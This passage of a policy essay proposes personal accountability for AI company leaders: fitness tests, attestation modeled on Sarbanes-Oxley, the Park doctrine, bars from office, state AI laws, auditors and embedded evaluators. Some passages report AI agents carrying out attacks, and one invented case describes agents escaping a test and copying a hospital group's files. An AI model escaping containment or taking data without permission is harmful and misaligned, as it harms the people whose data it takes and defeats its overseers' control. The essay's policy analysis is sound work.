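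A better test would cover the few people who can order or prevent a dangerous release. At the five leading American developers, these are the chief executive, the executive who must approve a release on safety grounds, and anyone whose votes control the company. That is about a dozen people if it includes Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Google. The test has to cover controlling owners because a founder who failed it could otherwise appoint a compliant deputy. British regulators already vet people who want to buy a large stake in a bank, and can suspend the votes attached to the shares if they object.

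A fitness test would need only four criteria: candour with boards and regulators, proper handling of conflicts of interest, willingness to be overruled, and the ability to understand safety test results. The regulator would look at documents and at references from former boards and colleagues, and could question the candidate under oath. Private relationships would count only if they involved coercion, power over a subordinate, or concealment from people who needed to know. The regulator could not refuse a candidate because of their opinions about AI policy or humanity's future.

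A panel of three would decide on new appointments after the regulator's staff had investigated and presented the case. The panel could approve someone with conditions or for a limited time, as Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority can. The regulator would have to persuade a federal court to remove someone already in post. American judges have relevant experience, since the Securities and Exchange Commission can already ask them to bar unfit people from leading listed companies. A credible allegation would be enough to start an inquiry, but removal would need clear and convincing evidence.

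Approval would last three years, with an earlier review after a serious incident or new evidence of deceit. A rejected candidate could appeal to a court and get a decision within weeks. During an appeal, an executive already in post could keep the title and salary but not take part in release decisions. Current leaders would have to apply too. When the British regime began, people who already had approval for equivalent jobs kept it without a new assessment, but the same concession in AI would exempt nearly everyone the test was meant for.

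The four invented executives show what such a test could achieve. Ames, who falsely told her board that lawyers had waived a safety review, would risk removal if the regulator could prove she lied. Boyd, who hid an affair with a customer's executive, and Dunn, who would welcome AI replacing humanity, would probably keep their posts with conditions. Cole, who gambled with other people's lives, might well pass too, because she is candid, competent and willing to obey her board. A fitness test therefore cannot replace rules about which models a company may release.

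### Political misuse

A government with the power to remove AI executives could use it against its critics. The Oppenheimer case is one warning, and a more recent one is President Trump's March 2025 order to withdraw security clearances from opponents including Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. A president could also use the power to protect a favourite. Trump might have pressed a panel of his own appointees to reinstate Huang as hard as he pressed Nvidia's board.

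The reply is that a fitness test could be designed to be harder to misuse than a security clearance. Clearances are easy to misuse because agencies can refuse or revoke them over any doubt and judges rarely look at the merits. The proposed test would use narrow criteria, require published reasons, and leave removals to a court that does not answer to the president. A leader could also defend herself by showing that the regulator had overlooked the same conduct by one of its allies. The government can already use contracts and export licences to punish a company it dislikes, with fewer safeguards than these.

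This answers the objection only where judges are independent and governments obey them. Elsewhere, the power to choose who runs the leading AI companies would probably be more dangerous than an unfit executive. Even in the United States, the panel that decides on new appointments would be easier to influence than a court, which is a reason to allow a quick appeal and keep the criteria few.

### New entrants and relocation

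Established companies can afford lawyers to guide their leaders through an official test, but a start-up may not be able to. A slow regulator could also leave a company without a leader for months. Both problems are manageable. The test would apply only to companies training models near the frontier, which already spend far more on computing than any assessment would cost. The PRA charges nothing for senior manager applications. The FCA (2026) reports that it now decides 94.7% of senior manager applications within two months. British firms can fill a vacancy temporarily while they prepare an application, and AI companies would need a similar rule in case a chief executive died or resigned suddenly.

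Regulators may also prefer candidates who resemble the people they already know. Someone who had argued with former employers about safety could have worse references than someone who had always kept quiet. The panel would have to ask what each dispute was about and treat a record of reporting bad news as evidence of fitness.

A company could also move abroad, or a rejected executive could start again in a country without a test. The law should therefore apply to anyone who sells frontier models to Americans or trains them in American data centres, wherever the company is based. British rules already cover some managers who work abroad. To escape the test, a company would then have to give up a very large market and find enough chips and electricity elsewhere, which few could do quickly.

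But an executive who was willing to make that sacrifice could still build a dangerous model overseas, and its effects would cross borders. Countries could agree to recognise one another's bans, as long as each ban followed a fair hearing. Governments that want their own AI industry would have a reason to refuse, and might welcome a talented executive whom the United States had rejected.

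## Personal responsibility for what the company does

A fitness test helps decide who may lead a company, but not who is held responsible when the company does something wrong. Usually the company pays a fine, so its stockholders bear the cost. Personal liability makes an individual legally responsible as well as the company. American law already imposes it on some executives outside AI. They must certify their company's accounts, a few have been convicted over dangers they failed to prevent, and those found unfit can be barred from office.

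### Signing for the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act relies on attestation, in which a named person signs a statement that something is true and faces a penalty if they know it is false. Under section 302, the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company must sign such a statement with each quarterly and annual report. They state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood or misleading omission, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. Under section 906, an executive who signs knowing that the report falls short faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation is wilful.

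The two executives must also take responsibility for the controls that bring important information to them, and state that they have told the auditors about any serious weakness in those controls. Otherwise a chief executive could avoid learning about problems and still sign honestly. Many executives now first ask their subordinates to sign similar statements about their own departments.

Researchers have found mixed effects from making executives vouch for their companies' accounts. In the summer of 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the heads of about 950 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), by Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem, found that share prices hardly reacted to whether they signed, so investors apparently learned little. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management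 in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), by Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys, found that companies had increasingly used accounting choices to flatter their profits until 2002, and then did so less. But managers turned to changing the business itself to hit their targets, for instance by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward.

The improvement can't be attributed to the signatures alone, because the same act created a regulator for auditors and the Enron scandal had caused widespread alarm. The shift in methods suggests a similar risk for AI, where an executive who has to sign for her company's test results might order easier tests.

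A signature also doesn't prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face trial under the new law. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, held him responsible and ordered him to pay $2.9 billion.

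Signing alone does not seem to make people more honest. A 2012 paper reported that people lied less if they signed a form before filling it in rather than after. Larger experiments by the same researchers and others failed to reproduce the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 over evidence of fabricated data. Where attestation works, it is probably because executives ask more questions before they sign and prosecutors have an easier case against executives who lie.

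### The manager who could have prevented it

In 1971 federal inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. They had already found a similar problem in Philadelphia. John Park, the company's president, asked his legal vice president about Baltimore and heard that the local manager was taking care of it. The inspectors returned in March 1972 and found rodents still getting at the food.

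A jury convicted Park of five minor offences, and the judge fined him $50 for each. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he intended harm or knew about the rats. An executive can escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. The court accepted that the standard was demanding, but called it "no more stringent than the public has a right to expect" of people who choose to run businesses that affect public health.

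This standard is higher because it allows fewer excuses, and the court's reason for it applies well to leaders of AI companies. The penalties are usually mild, but they can include prison. After eggs from an Iowa company gave thousands of people salmonella in 2010, its owner, Jack DeCoster, and his son Peter were each sentenced to three months in prison. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, although prosecutors had not shown that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

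The doctrine would be hard to apply to AI as the law stands. Food law forbids anyone to ship contaminated food, so Park's duty was to stop something illegal. American law has no equivalent ban on releasing an unsafe model, and nobody could write one precisely. A legislature could instead forbid companies from releasing a model without completing specified tests, and hold the chief executive responsible for violations.

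### Barring people from office

The SEC can ask a federal court to bar someone from serving as an officer or director of a listed company. It must prove that the person committed securities fraud and is unfit to serve. Judges consider how serious the fraud was, whether the person had done it before, and how likely it is to happen again.

In 2018 the SEC asked a court to bar Elon Musk from serving as an officer or director of a public company, alleging that he had misled investors by tweeting that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. He settled two days later without admitting or denying the allegation. He paid $20 million and gave up the chairmanship for three years, but remained chief executive. In 2023 a jury in a separate suit found him not liable to investors over the tweets.

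In March 2018 the SEC accused Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, of misleading investors. She accepted a 10-year ban on running listed companies, but Theranos was private, so she remained its chief executive until June, when prosecutors charged her with fraud. A jury later convicted her. A ban like hers would not remove the leader of a private AI developer either. British courts can disqualify a person from running any company, listed or not, for up to 15 years, and breaking the ban is a crime.

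For a very rich leader, being barred from office is a better penalty than a fine because it takes away the power to repeat the conduct. Like a fitness test, the bar would have to cover a founder's shareholder votes as well as his post.

### What the AI rules ask

Lawmakers in Europe and three American states have written rules for frontier AI developers, but the rules place the duties on companies. The table compares these rules with Sarbanes-Oxley. It also includes two California bills as their sponsors drafted them in 2025, neither of which had become law by the end of that year.

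| Rule | Is a person responsible? | What must someone state? | Who checks? | What follows a knowing falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Chief executive and finance chief | That the accounts are fair and the controls work, to their knowledge | Outside auditors and the SEC | Prison or a fine for the signer |
| EU AI Act | No, the provider | Facts about the model, its risks and serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | A company fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
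| California SB 53 | No, the developer | Its safety framework, risk assessments and certain incidents | State officials, who receive the reports | A company fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 (draft) | No, the developer | Whatever a private certifier requires | Certifiers approved by the attorney general | Possible loss of certification and the legal protection it brings |
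| California AB 1405 (draft) | The auditor, not the developer's leaders | The auditor's findings | A state agency that registers auditors and takes complaints | A complaint against the auditor |
| New York RAISE Act | Apparently not; the developer | Much the same as in California | A new office in the state's financial regulator | A company fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently not; the developer | Its safety practices and serious incidents | An independent auditor every year, from 2028 | Civil penalties for the company |
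| White House accord | No, though a board committee oversees safety | Nothing to the public or a regulator | An evaluator the company works with | Nothing |

California's law, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a duty of candour. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well a company follows its own safety framework. Large developers must also send the state a risk assessment of the models they use internally, normally every three months, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They exempted false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. They also cut the maximum penalty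 from $10 million to $1 million, according to another California Legislature analysis.

If a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue knowingly misled the European Commission, it could have to pay $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. In both places, a chief executive who signed the false report could avoid paying anything herself.

Illinois became the first state to require independent annual audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its act in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect in January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits don't become compulsory until January 2028. Members of the public can't sue under the act. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and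 audit requirements* says that the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency enforce it.

The White House accord of September 2026 sets out a more ambitious oversight structure than any of the state laws, but it has no legal force. Its signatories promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, outside evaluation and an independent board committee. The text, quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), leaves open the possibility of legislation: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. It would help a director on one of the new committees know whom to question, but a regulator could not use it to act on a false answer.

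Prosecutors can also use older laws. On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for breaking consumer protection law and creating a public nuisance. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that he called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes an allegation more relevant to candour, that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and withheld "the full universe of incidents". OpenAI replied that it had been transparent, had published a technical report and had notified the organisations affected, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegations. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, so even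 a complete victory for the state would not decide what any executive knew.

### Staff who speak up

Investigators usually need someone inside a company to tell them where to look. California's law protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to deal with it. A large developer must also let them report anonymously inside the company. But legislators removed contractors from the protection, and an engineer who finds a problem outside her job may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. Illinois will add confidential reporting channels and its own protection for employees in 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

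California's list of people to whom staff can safely report does not include outside evaluators. This became important in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes their account. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, all three deny leaking to the press and write that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

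Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who give away its secrets, but if staff can't tell which conversations with an evaluator it allows, the careful ones will stay silent. Written rules on what staff may say, agreed with the evaluators in advance, would protect both the company and its staff.

### Auditors and who pays them

An auditor can find things that no employee reports, but only if she has a reason to look hard. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to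 repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

Illinois lets developers hire their own auditors, as companies in Gujarat did before the experiment. The state could improve its law by assigning auditors to companies and rechecking a sample of their work, without changing what the auditors look for.

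AI auditors also have a harder job than accountants, who can compare a company's books with detailed rules. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the settings of the tests. An auditor can still establish whether the company ran the tests it promised, recorded its incidents and told its board. These facts are more useful than test results for judging a leader's honesty.

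### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. As of December both companies have arrangements in place, on very different terms.

On September 18, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, before settling how much the evaluators would see. On October 15, the company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the July attack. METR will publish its results. In November, a METR report found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, although the company was calling for a slower pace. That review began under an older arrangement, and an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that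 the company had "redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Accenture is a less convincing choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial relationship to protect. Sarbanes-Oxley bars accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, partly because Enron had paid its auditor more for other services than for the audit.

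OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16: Apollo Research, Transluce, METR, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, another nonprofit laboratory, agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December.

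*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, can request redactions, and does not allow it to publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Transluce takes no payment, otherwise keeps editorial control, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the foundation's board. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that, in Apollo's case, employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can't have a substantive conversation with the assessors unless OpenAI knows about it. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

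OpenAI has begun something useful, but it falls short of what Altman promised. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. The projects examine how models behave, so a leader who misled her board could still pass all four.

### A report that omits an incident

Evans, another invented chief executive, runs a private American AI company. In May several of her company's agents get out of a test and spend two days copying files from a hospital group's server. Nobody is hurt. Her head of safety emails her about it that week. In July Evans signs the company's public safety report, which lists two trivial incidents and leaves this one out.

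The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) might not have required the company to report the incident. Its provision on losing control of a model covers only cases that cause death or injury. Another provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could still argue that the published report was misleading. The company would reply that stolen files have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but that reply is weak if the agents could have shut the hospitals down as easily as they copied files. Even so, the worst outcome under this law would be a $1 million fine for the company, and Evans's signature would not increase the penalty.

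Suppose the law required an attestation, like the one for accounts, that the report lists every known case in which a model entered an outside system without permission. Evans would have committed a crime, and the email would prove that she knew. The attestation should cover facts, such as which tests the company ran, their results, which incidents it knows about and who objected to a release. If she had only to state that her models were "safe", she could defend almost any answer as an opinion.

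If the email had stopped at her deputy, Evans would not be guilty of lying unless she had vouched for a reporting system she knew didn't work. Even if she hadn't, the rule in *Park* would hold her responsible, since she had the authority to make sure such news reached her. But she shouldn't go to prison for trusting a deputy who hid something. A fine and an order to repair the system would be enough.

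A court could bar a leader from running any frontier AI developer once it found that she had lied, even if no disaster had followed. A few years might be long enough for a single lie about an incident that hurt nobody, but a much longer bar would be reasonable if she had deceived regulators before.

All of this depends on somebody outside the company learning about the hospital incident. The head of safety could go to the attorney general with the law's protection. An Illinois auditor might compare the report with the company's internal log. An evaluator working under Apollo's terms who heard about the incident from an engineer could publish it only if the company formally confirmed it or she found independent evidence. She could say publicly that the company had declined to confirm something, which would at least give a regulator a place to start.

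### Whether liability encourages concealment

Executives who face punishment for incidents have a reason to hide them. Suppose that reporting an incident costs an executive $5 million, made up of a $4 million penalty and $1 million in lost pay and reputation. If she hides it, she has a 30% chance of being caught, which would cost her the same $5 million plus a $10 million penalty for hiding it. Hiding it therefore costs her 30% of $15 million, or $4.5 million on average, so she hides it.

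Either of two changes would persuade her to report the incident. If prompt reporting cut the penalty for the incident to $1 million, she would pay only $2 million by reporting. If the chance of discovery rose to 40% instead, hiding the incident would cost her $6 million on average, and she would report it even without leniency. The objection is therefore a good one against liability for incidents, as in *Park*, when that liability comes without leniency or reliable detection, but it is a poor one against liability for lying. With no penalty for the incident itself, she would pay $1 million by reporting and an average of $3.3 million by hiding it.

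Aviation shows that leniency can work on a large scale. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which has received about two million reports. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an accidental violation if she reported it within 10 days. The scheme excludes crimes and accidents, and an AI version should also exclude deliberate or repeated violations. Leniency for the executive shouldn't reduce what the company owes to anyone it harmed.

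A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raises a related worry that a ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to say nothing about catastrophic risk. Any law that regulates only voluntary statements has this problem. A compulsory attestation largely avoids it, because an executive who has to answer a specific question can't protect herself by keeping quiet.

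### Able candidates and scapegoats

Personal liability could also put good people off the job. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang found in *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Supply and Demand for Directors* (2009) that insurance premiums for directors and officers roughly doubled after the act, and that companies paid directors more. Companies still filled the posts, and frontier AI developers can easily afford such costs. They probably should not regret losing a candidate who will not sign a statement that she has disclosed the incidents she knows about. The objection is stronger against liability without intent, which could punish a conscientious leader for a subordinate's mistake, and this is a reason to keep those penalties small.

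The scapegoat problem is more serious. In 2016 hackers stole data about 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, arranged to pay them $100,000 and had them falsely state in signed agreements that they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation, and he received three years' probation. Prosecutors charged nobody above him. Whether or not anyone else deserved to be charged, a safety chief at an AI company could conclude that she will be the one prosecuted if her superiors decide to keep an incident quiet.

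Requiring a signature that the chief executive can't delegate makes it less likely that her subordinates' statements to her will shift the blame to them. Those statements would instead help to show who knew what. A safety chief who had recorded her objection or reported the incident upward should have a complete defence. But prosecutors may still prefer to charge a middle manager, whose emails tend to be more explicit.

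### Oaths and professional codes

Some people would rather have AI leaders swear an oath, as many new doctors do. An oath can express a duty that is too broad for a statute, and it costs almost nothing. In 2009, graduating students at Harvard Business School wrote one for managers, promising to serve the greater good, but a manager who breaks that promise can keep managing.

Codes of conduct have the same weakness. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computing professionals, has a code of ethics and can expel members who violate it, but nobody needs to be a member to run an AI company. Reading the code may not change much, either. In an experiment with students and professional developers, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) found that showing participants the code had no effect on how they said they would handle ethical problems at work.

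Doctors take their profession's rules more seriously because a medical board can take away their licences. Since 2015, Dutch bank employees have had to take an oath that includes putting customers' interests first. An independent disciplinary body can fine those who break the accompanying rules up to €25,000 or ban them from the industry for up to three years. An oath for AI leaders would need a body with similar powers. The five companies couldn't run it themselves, because they would be judging their own chief executives or their competitors'.
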